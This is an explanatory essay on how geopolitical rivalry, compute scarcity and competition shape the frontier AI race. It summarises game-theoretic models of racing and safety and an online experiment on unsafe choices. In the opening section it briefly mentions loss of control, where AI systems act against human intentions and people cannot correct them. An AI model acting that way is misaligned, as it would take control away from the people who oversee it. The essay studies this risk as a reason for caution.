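# How geopolitical rivalry, scarce resources and climate pressure affect the race to build frontier AI

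## What is the frontier AI race, and how could scarcity and rivalry affect it?

The frontier AI race is the competition to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these systems. Governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, encourage and regulate the companies and watch each other. Many people say that rivalry between states, shortages of chips, electricity and minerals, and the strains of climate change make the race faster and more dangerous. The dangers they have in mind range from badly tested products to war and loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct them. But each of these forces may not have the effect people expect, since shortages can also slow the race.

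### Frontier AI and compute

Frontier AI is defined by what it can do, and no technical line separates it from other AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by Chinese and British researchers, also defines it by capability, with no threshold for a model's size or the computing used to build it. The researchers expect the boundary to move as the technology improves, so a developer must keep improving its models to stay at the frontier.

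Compute is shorthand for computing capacity, meaning the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Developers first train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, which occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. Further training then refines the model. Demand for chips continues after training ends because the released model uses compute for every answer. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, use more compute per answer than older models did.

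The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute five of the top developers had at the end of 2025. The unit is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Developer | Compute, end of 2025 (90% range), in millions of H100-equivalents | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
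| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Mostly rented from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | SpaceX, which also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google |

The ranges overlap so much that the order at the top is uncertain, but the growth is much clearer. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Spending has kept rising since. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In the same tracker, the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

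Developers need more than chips. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how states compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) add electricity, water, data and skilled workers to the list, and stress that these become available on different schedules. A country with plenty of chips can still stall if it lacks the power or cooling water to run them. The newest AI hardware makes this more likely because it draws more electricity than older servers and gives off enough heat to need liquid cooling, which many existing data centres cannot supply.

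### What safety costs

A developer can use an hour of a chip's time to train a stronger model, serve paying customers or do safety research, but not all three. This is the simplest form of the speed-safety trade-off, in which compute or time devoted to safety delays capability, and vice versa.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models and perhaps $2.7 billion on running them for customers, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which includes safety in the research figure and doesn't list it separately. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Tae Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its most intense internal conversations were about who gets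 it.

Safety researchers have lost out in the competition for compute at least once. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". Five people familiar with the team's work supported this account and said the problem grew worse after the fight between OpenAI's board and its chief executive in late 2023. Office politics may therefore have contributed alongside commercial pressure, but nothing in the episode points to rivalry with China as a cause.

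Companies face the same choice with time as with compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. They describe a similar choice for countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that they think others will skip. The trade-off has limits, because customers also pay for reliability and some safety work also improves the product.

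### Three contests under one name

People use "AI race" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Companies compete for customers. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, profit drives this contest, and revenue and market share are the best measures of who is ahead. The competitors also trade with each other in the equipment they need to compete, whereas Britain did not lease battleships to Germany during their naval arms race before the First World War. Anthropic, for example, rents some of the chips it runs on from SpaceX, which owns another developer in the table above.

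States compete for power, and AI is one possible source of it. Industrialisation is the historical case that worries governments. In 1790 China had roughly a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, uses these figures to argue that AI's larger long-run advantages may come from civilian uses. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", makes global dominance its goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is yet pursuing superintelligence as urgently as the United States.

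The strict definition of an arms race is narrower. Scharre takes it from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who wrote in 1979 that two or more states are in an arms race when their military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing militarily, not for domestic reasons. The states must also be roughly matched and have closely linked foreign policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10% and sometimes as much as 25%.

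AI falls well short of that test. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget, and in a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez he put the share at roughly 1%. Wallace measured growth in spending, not shares of a budget, but a share this small limits how much AI can add to growth. If AI takes 1% of military spending, doubling it in a year adds one percentage point to the growth of the total, which is far too little to turn an ordinary build-up into the kind Wallace described. Private investment in AI is far larger, but most of it does not go into weapons.

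These distinctions matter because easing one contest may not ease another. Better relations between Washington and Beijing will not slow a release that OpenAI hurries because of Anthropic, and an agreement among American companies will not restore a safety rule that a government waives for fear of China. The contests do intensify each other, since the same few companies take part in both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes the same logic in the military and corporate races, in which each participant acts sensibly for itself and everyone ends up worse off.

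### The security dilemma and the decisive lead

States can fall into that pattern even when none of them wants to attack. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Robert Jervis set out the standard version of the idea in 1978. Scharre gives the example of poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French research. Both sides suffered more, and neither gained a great military advantage. The harm comes from the rival's reaction, since the first state would be safer if the rival accepted its weaker position. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that arming is sometimes rational even when a rival will follow.

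With AI, the largest fear is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people, could do AI research. It would help build a better AI, which would do better research, and this loop might quickly lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. A state slightly ahead when the loop began could finish far ahead, perhaps able to find an enemy's missile submarines or stop the enemy's missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of this could set off an intense security dilemma, because no government can be sure it would get a second chance.

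There are serious doubts about each step. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other sceptics expect spies to erase any lead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute the self-improvement loop itself. They argue that a lasting lead would require exponential gains from self-improvement, whereas technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and that chips and electricity would hold the leader back. Researchers do already use AI heavily to develop AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding agents has recently been doubling about every month. But heavy use doesn't show whether the gains compound, which is what the two sides disagree about.

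### Is "race" the right word?

Most scholars who have studied the question reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that even these scholars, who consider the nuclear comparison useful, tend to agree. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. They accept that an arms race in military AI could take place within the wider contest, and several prefer the term "technology race".

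Arbel and Tokson go further and reject the word "race" altogether. They argue that AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. A temporary lead brings modest rewards, and the only way to make it permanent would be to conquer or cripple the competitor, which few people mean when they talk about winning. Leads are also hard to keep. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, which are much harder to copy than an idea.

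Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that a race needs a defined goal (people don't speak of a GDP race, for example), but they think AI development may have one, which is to build any AI powerful enough to confer a decisive strategic advantage. They add that losing the race would be much less frightening if no such advantage were possible. Much of the disagreement over the word "race" is therefore about whether a decisive lead is possible, and it will probably last until that question is settled.

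The word "race" is still accurate in one respect. Each side gains from being earlier and sets its speed by the other's, even if there is no finish line. Despite his objections, Scharre expects the belief in a race to tempt militaries into fielding AI before they have tested it. The V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, shows the danger of rushing tests. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The pressure in that case came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

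Talk of a race can also help to bring one about. Arbel and Tokson argue that when officials announce a race and spend accordingly, the other side takes the spending as proof of hostile intent and responds to it. In the United States, such talk also serves as a central argument for light regulation, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents.

### How a pressure can act on the race

Scarcity and rivalry can affect the race in three ways. They can change how much competitors want to speed up, as when a rival's breakthrough alarms a government. They can change how fast competitors are able to go, which depends on chips, power and other inputs. They can also change whether rivals are able to agree on limits, which requires some trust and some way to check that each side complies.

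In Clancy and Naugle's model, a shortage affects what states have reason to do as well as what they are able to do. Growing demand exposes a gap in supply, of electricity for example, which prompts a government to invest. The new capacity arrives after a delay and allows more growth, which exposes the next gap. When two states are rivals, each also has a reason to attack the other's supplies, by cyberattack, economic pressure or force. Clancy and Naugle mention Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Their model is qualitative and they present its predictions as hypotheses, so it shows how scarcity could increase rivalry but not by how much.

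The United States already uses export controls, which are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad, to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. A chip embargo leaves a rival with less compute than it would otherwise have, which makes it less able to speed up AI development. But the rival may well want to go faster, because the embargo proves to its government that other countries will use its dependence against it and gives it a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

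A chip embargo can also make it harder to agree on a joint slowdown. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one interpretation that Hatz reports is that the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A government under a chip embargo could easily see a proposed slowdown the same way, particularly if the proposal came from the country imposing the embargo. This distrust may last even if the rival eventually makes its own chips and the shortage ends.

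## Why would competition lead a developer to accept more risk?

A developer that causes an AI disaster would probably suffer from it too, so it has a selfish reason to be careful, but competition can outweigh that reason. To show how, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Their models are mainly useful for showing what the danger depends on. They cannot give a real probability of disaster, because they leave out most of the real world and many of their numbers are made up.

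### A race between two teams

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, later published in a journal in 2016. In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

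Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the gap between them g, the leader's safety level s and the enmity e.

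1. To overtake, the laggard must make up the gap by being less careful. It wins if its safety level is just below s − g.
2. Winning this way is worth about s − g to the laggard, because that is its chance of success.
3. Staying behind is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e.
4. The laggard therefore stays behind as long as s − g is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ g/e.
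5. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the lead, so it chooses a safety level of g/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity.

Suppose the enmity is 0.5. If the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%.

The leader in the close race can't become more careful without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.5, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. Both teams would gain if the laggard could make a binding commitment not to overtake. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the laggard's from 0.1 to 0.25.

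### Enmity, extra teams and information

The size of the gap depends partly on luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table applies their formulas to a case where each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The columns differ in what the teams know before choosing their safety levels.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows everyone's |
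|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the danger because a team will risk more to stop a rival it hates from winning. Adding teams usually raises it too, partly because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams racing alone. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

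In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about their rivals' strength or their own. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, so it cuts fewer. If it learns that a rival is close, it knows that slightly reducing safety could decide the outcome.

This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the model to states and lets luck affect the outcome. When luck matters little, the rule for two competitors and the warning about information still apply. When luck matters more, a state gains less from a small lead and takes fewer risks to get one. The race is then safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when those capabilities are secret, because states that discover a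 wide gap compete less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that the Soviet Union was close in space technology, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite. In the missile race, because of secrecy, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. By 1961, when the US government learned the truth, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Had he known that Germany would fail to build an atomic bomb, Albert Einstein later wrote, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." These cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival change how fast a country moves, but weaker evidence about safety, because faster spending doesn't always mean fewer precautions.

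### Three labs and a shared danger

In these models each team makes only one choice. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead tracks the danger month by month through a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equally matched labs decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They spend another 5% on safety research and use the rest to serve customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends more months exposed to the dangers at each level, but in Gan's main scenario the extra knowledge matters more.

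In Gan's model, three racing labs put half their compute into capability research, get through the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs at the level that maximises their combined profits. Under that rule, the labs would put only 0.06% of their compute into capability research, the takeoff period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5.8%. Progress would be slow but would not halt, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By the end of the period, 0.06% would be more computing power than the racing labs used for capability research at the start. If every lab also had to put 25% of its compute into safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6% with racing and 4.1% under a common rule.

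Two forces make the racing labs go so much faster. The first is an externality, which here means harm that one party's actions cause to others. If one of the three labs speeds up, only that lab finishes sooner, but all three face the extra danger equally because a catastrophe would wipe out every lab. The lab gets the whole benefit of speeding up and bears only a third of the harm to the industry. Gan leaves out harm to the public, so a lab's real share of the total harm would be far smaller.

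Competition for a commercial prize adds to this. A lab that arrives earlier improves its chance of winning, but only by reducing its rivals' chances. If all three labs speed up equally, each still has a one-in-three chance of winning, but together they have increased the danger.

Gan measures the strength of each force by asking how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a lab accepts the delay. The unit is cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from every month. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. For N labs, the reduction a racing lab demands is

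N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ (kappa) is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's final value. With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, so the sum comes to about 0.083. A common rule would accept the extra month for a reduction of only 0.0025, which covers the cost of waiting. Of the difference, the externality adds 0.005 and the contest adds 0.075.

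The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each force separately. The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Scenario | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
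| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest while labs still ignore some of the danger they add closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs already count all of that danger, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because the effects of competition and ignored danger multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as a lab that counts all of it.

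### Where Gan's numbers come from

These percentages are less reliable than they look because Gan did not measure how much an early arrival helps a lab. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose the value of κ that produces that share. This method attributes to the contest all the speed that the cost of waiting and the externality can't explain, even if labs actually hurry for some other reason, perhaps because their leaders think catastrophe is unlikely.

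Gan takes four other inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk, the three companies, and a fall in risk to 40% if regulators limit how much danger each company may create. Gan uses that fall to work out how much safety research achieves. The forecasters said they were highly uncertain and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". Gan's own assumptions cover the size of the prize, the growth of compute, and how the danger is split between using a model and training a stronger one.

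The contest matters less if the risk at full speed is lower. When Gan repeats the calculation at 25%, the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65% to 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. Below about 11.8%, the model can't match the assumed speed, because the losses from waiting and the externality are enough to push the labs past it without any contest. This is a serious problem, since the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risks of 5 to 10%. Gan answers that those surveys cover all possible futures, including slow ones, and that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than average. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the risk is above 11.8%.

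The fit also fails when the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that hurrying reduces the time spent in danger, and no value of κ makes labs put exactly half their compute into capability research. The labs still race in these cases. When Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the takeoff to 12 months, they put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows.

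### What open source would do

One of Gan's results is that labs would slow down if they all published every capability finding immediately, contrary to the common worry that open-source AI speeds up the race. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. The externality would disappear too, because each lab's research would speed up all three labs. Each would get a third of the benefit and bear a third of the danger, so it would weigh the two in the same proportion as the industry would. The labs would then adopt the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

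Real open-source releases differ because companies keep some research private and publish the rest after a delay, which gives them a head start. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, a factor Gan leaves out. The result explains why secrecy strengthens the incentive to race, but it does not reliably predict what would happen if one company released its latest model.

A single lab slowing down also does little to reduce the risk. When one lab adopts the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab. Gan is also doubtful about voluntary audits that don't limit speed, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026.

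### How rivalry between states enters

The prize in Gan's model is commercial, but governments also fear a rival's power. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put this into a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

Catalini and colleagues argue that if safety work slows progress, a state that pauses alone will fall behind, so both states reduce safety to the minimum they can accept. The rivalry coefficient, ψ (psi), measures how much a state minds its rival's strength. A state with a coefficient of 0 ignores its rival, while a state with a coefficient of 1 cares only about the difference in strength between them.

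The formula has no term for disaster. If the rival carries on regardless, the state subtracts the same amount for the rival's capability whether it pauses or races, so the rivalry coefficient doesn't affect its decision. Rivalry would affect the decision if the formula included the risk of disaster and a pause reduced that risk.

In an example with invented numbers, a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it pauses. Its rival races and reaches 10 either way. The chance of disaster is 30% if both race and 10% if only the rival does. The state loses 15 in a disaster and otherwise gets the value in the formula.

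| Rivalry coefficient | Expected value of racing | Expected value of pausing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 × (10 − 2) − 0.3 × 15 = 1.1 | 0.9 × (6 − 2) − 0.1 × 15 = 2.1 | Pause |
| 1 | 0.7 × (10 − 10) − 0.3 × 15 = −4.5 | 0.9 × (6 − 10) − 0.1 × 15 = −5.1 | Race |

The choice switches at a coefficient of 0.7. A pause makes survival more likely in both rows, but a state with a high coefficient puts less value on surviving in a world where its rival is stronger. Enmity has the same effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Similarly, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, whereas a bitter enemy close behind may take the risk.

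In the second row, the state races even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had raced. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region". Both states would prefer a shared pause, which would preserve the balance of power and remove the danger of racing, but a state that paused alone would end up even worse off than if it had raced. The suggested remedies change the payoffs, for example by making developers pay for the damage they risk, which would be much easier to impose on a company than on a government.

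Companies can fall into the same trap without any rivalry between states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. A rivalry coefficient strengthens this reasoning, but the formula does not give its size for Washington or Beijing.

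### If safety does not cost speed

All these models assume a trade-off between speed and safety, but some safety work also makes the product better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should therefore make companies spend more on preventing many kinds of accident. The exception is rare catastrophes, which customers don't see and a company in a hurry can put off thinking about. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capability, so it would rather make companies publish their safety work than ask an inspector to decide which research counts as safety.

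The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* would all choose total safety if precautions didn't slow development, since skipping them would gain nothing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more money can also reduce the danger when only a few compete, because the firms spend part of it on safety.

Better safety research doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. When Gan assumes this research is 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed. But the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder, so the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, racing harder still cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

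### If arriving first is worth less

Arbel and Tokson's doubts about lasting leads matter a great deal, because when Gan makes the contest half as sensitive to arrival dates, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 29 months and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. But a lab doesn't need to believe in a decisive victory to find speed worthwhile, since even Gan's original setting is far from winner-takes-all. With the original κ of 0.075, a four-month lead like the one OpenAI's first reasoning model had over DeepSeek's would raise a lab's chance of winning against a single equal rival from 50% to 57%.

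Even a small prize can lead developers to take great risks if a slight advantage decides who wins it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each choose how freely their AI may act. More freedom makes the AI more competitive but also more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a slight edge almost guarantees victory, every developer removes all restrictions, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe, because each considers only the next small step, which adds little danger and almost secures the prize.

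In Polborn's model, two competitors is the worst case, and adding more makes each of them more careful because a small advantage is less likely to decide a crowded contest. Gan finds that the risk instead rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, also find that more firms mean more danger, because dividing the industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

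The disagreement comes from how the models add up danger. In Polborn's model, total risk depends only on the most reckless developer, and a developer that takes more risk than the others faces all the extra risk it creates. In Gan's main version, as more labs join, each accounts for a smaller share of the danger and so has less reason to slow down. In another version, where every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, competitive pressure peaks at three labs and then declines, although total risk still rises in every case tested, up to five labs. The safety argument for merging AI companies therefore depends on how danger accumulates, and there is little evidence to settle that question.

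### If disaster does not strike everyone

In the race between two teams, a disaster that would hurt both makes them less careful than one that would hurt only the team that causes it. A laggard that stays behind is already exposed to the leader's mistakes, so taking the lead adds less to its risk. Suppose instead that a disaster hurts only the team that causes it and leaves the other as well off as if it had lost. The same steps as before then give the leader a safety level of 1 − e + g. With an enmity (e) of 0.5 and a gap (g) of 0.1, that is 0.6, compared with 0.2 when a disaster hurts both teams, and the chance of disaster is 40% rather than 80%. At the maximum enmity of 1, the change makes no difference, because the laggard thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

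Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous, as a rival's biological weapons research might be, and find that both sides then take less care. Each side bears the burden of its own precautions, but the other side gets part of the benefit.

The risk of a shared disaster can still hold rivals back if it is high enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers two sides that have paused. A side that breaks the pause gains W if its AI works and loses D if it causes a disaster, so breaking the pause is a bad bet when the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is only 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses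 while both sides are waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can change speed at any time, likewise finds that more dangerous technology favours slowing down.

In the example with a rivalry coefficient of 1, winning alone is worth 4 and a disaster is worth −15. A shared pause would therefore hold if a lone racer had more than a 21% chance of causing a disaster. In the example that chance is 10%, so each state would be tempted to break the pause. Whether a pause holds can depend on how likely leaders think a disaster is.

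The American scientists who built the atomic bomb had to make such an estimate while they believed they were racing Germany. Some feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the atmosphere and end life on earth. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn thinks such precision was "pure fantasy", since the real uncertainty was whether the scientists had the right theory. They sometimes had the wrong one, as when an early hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the force its designers had calculated because they had misjudged one of the ingredients in the fuel.

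## Do people and companies cut safety when they fear falling behind?

Game theory predicts what developers would do if they calculated their interests correctly, but evidence on what people and companies actually do is more limited. It comes from experiments with paid volunteers, role-playing games, and AI companies' public changes to their policies. This evidence suggests that people often take less care when a rival does, and that companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors do. There is much weaker evidence on whether fear of losing has made any company's AI more dangerous. When companies and their staff name the source of the pressure, they mostly name other companies rather than foreign states.

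### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each of them to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. Each player then saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. In a tie, each got 50.

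Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

The drawback was that each Unsafe move raised the winner's risk of losing everything earned in the race. Losers faced no such risk. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half of that. At the end, the computer drew lots to decide whether the winner lost the earnings.

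The researchers recruited 471 people, and 338 entered the main analysis. Most of the others failed a comprehension test or ran out of time. The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person played Unsafe.

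| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe moves after round 1 | Period of data collection | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | November 2024 to July 2025 | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | June to July 2024 | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | August to October 2024 | 43% |

The 10% group played Unsafe more often, but Fernández Domingos and Han added it only after seeing the first results, and its members came from different countries than those in the other groups. After accounting for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the researchers could no longer be confident that the groups played differently.

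The scoring may help to explain why a 90% risk deterred people no more than a 60% one. In a nine-round game (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe finish with 59 points each. If one of them makes a single Unsafe move instead, that player wins by half a step, runs a risk of only 10% and can expect about 99 points. Choosing Unsafe every round against the same opponent would bring an expected score of only about 12. Even in the most dangerous version of the game, then, one Unsafe move greatly raises a player's expected score, as long as the other player doesn't make one too.

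### Copying a rival and catching up

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices. Such exploratory findings are less reliable than predictions made in advance, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the opponent had just played it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But in the kind of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

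The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is shakier. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, with a p-value of 0.048. A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. In a version that ignores the player's first move, the p-value is 0.113. The first result applies to players who had just chosen Safe against an opponent who also chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

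The rules also gave players who were behind a good reason to choose Unsafe. It earned 1.4 points more than Safe in any round, and players who went on to lose faced no penalty for choosing it. A real company that comes second, however, can still suffer from its own accidents.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model in which players imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When the maximum risk is 60%, the most successful strategy is to play Unsafe first and then copy the opponent's last move. At 90%, it is to play Safe first and then copy. The model fits the volunteers' choices best when it includes a lot of random behaviour, so it shows how copying could persist but doesn't prove that people reason this way.

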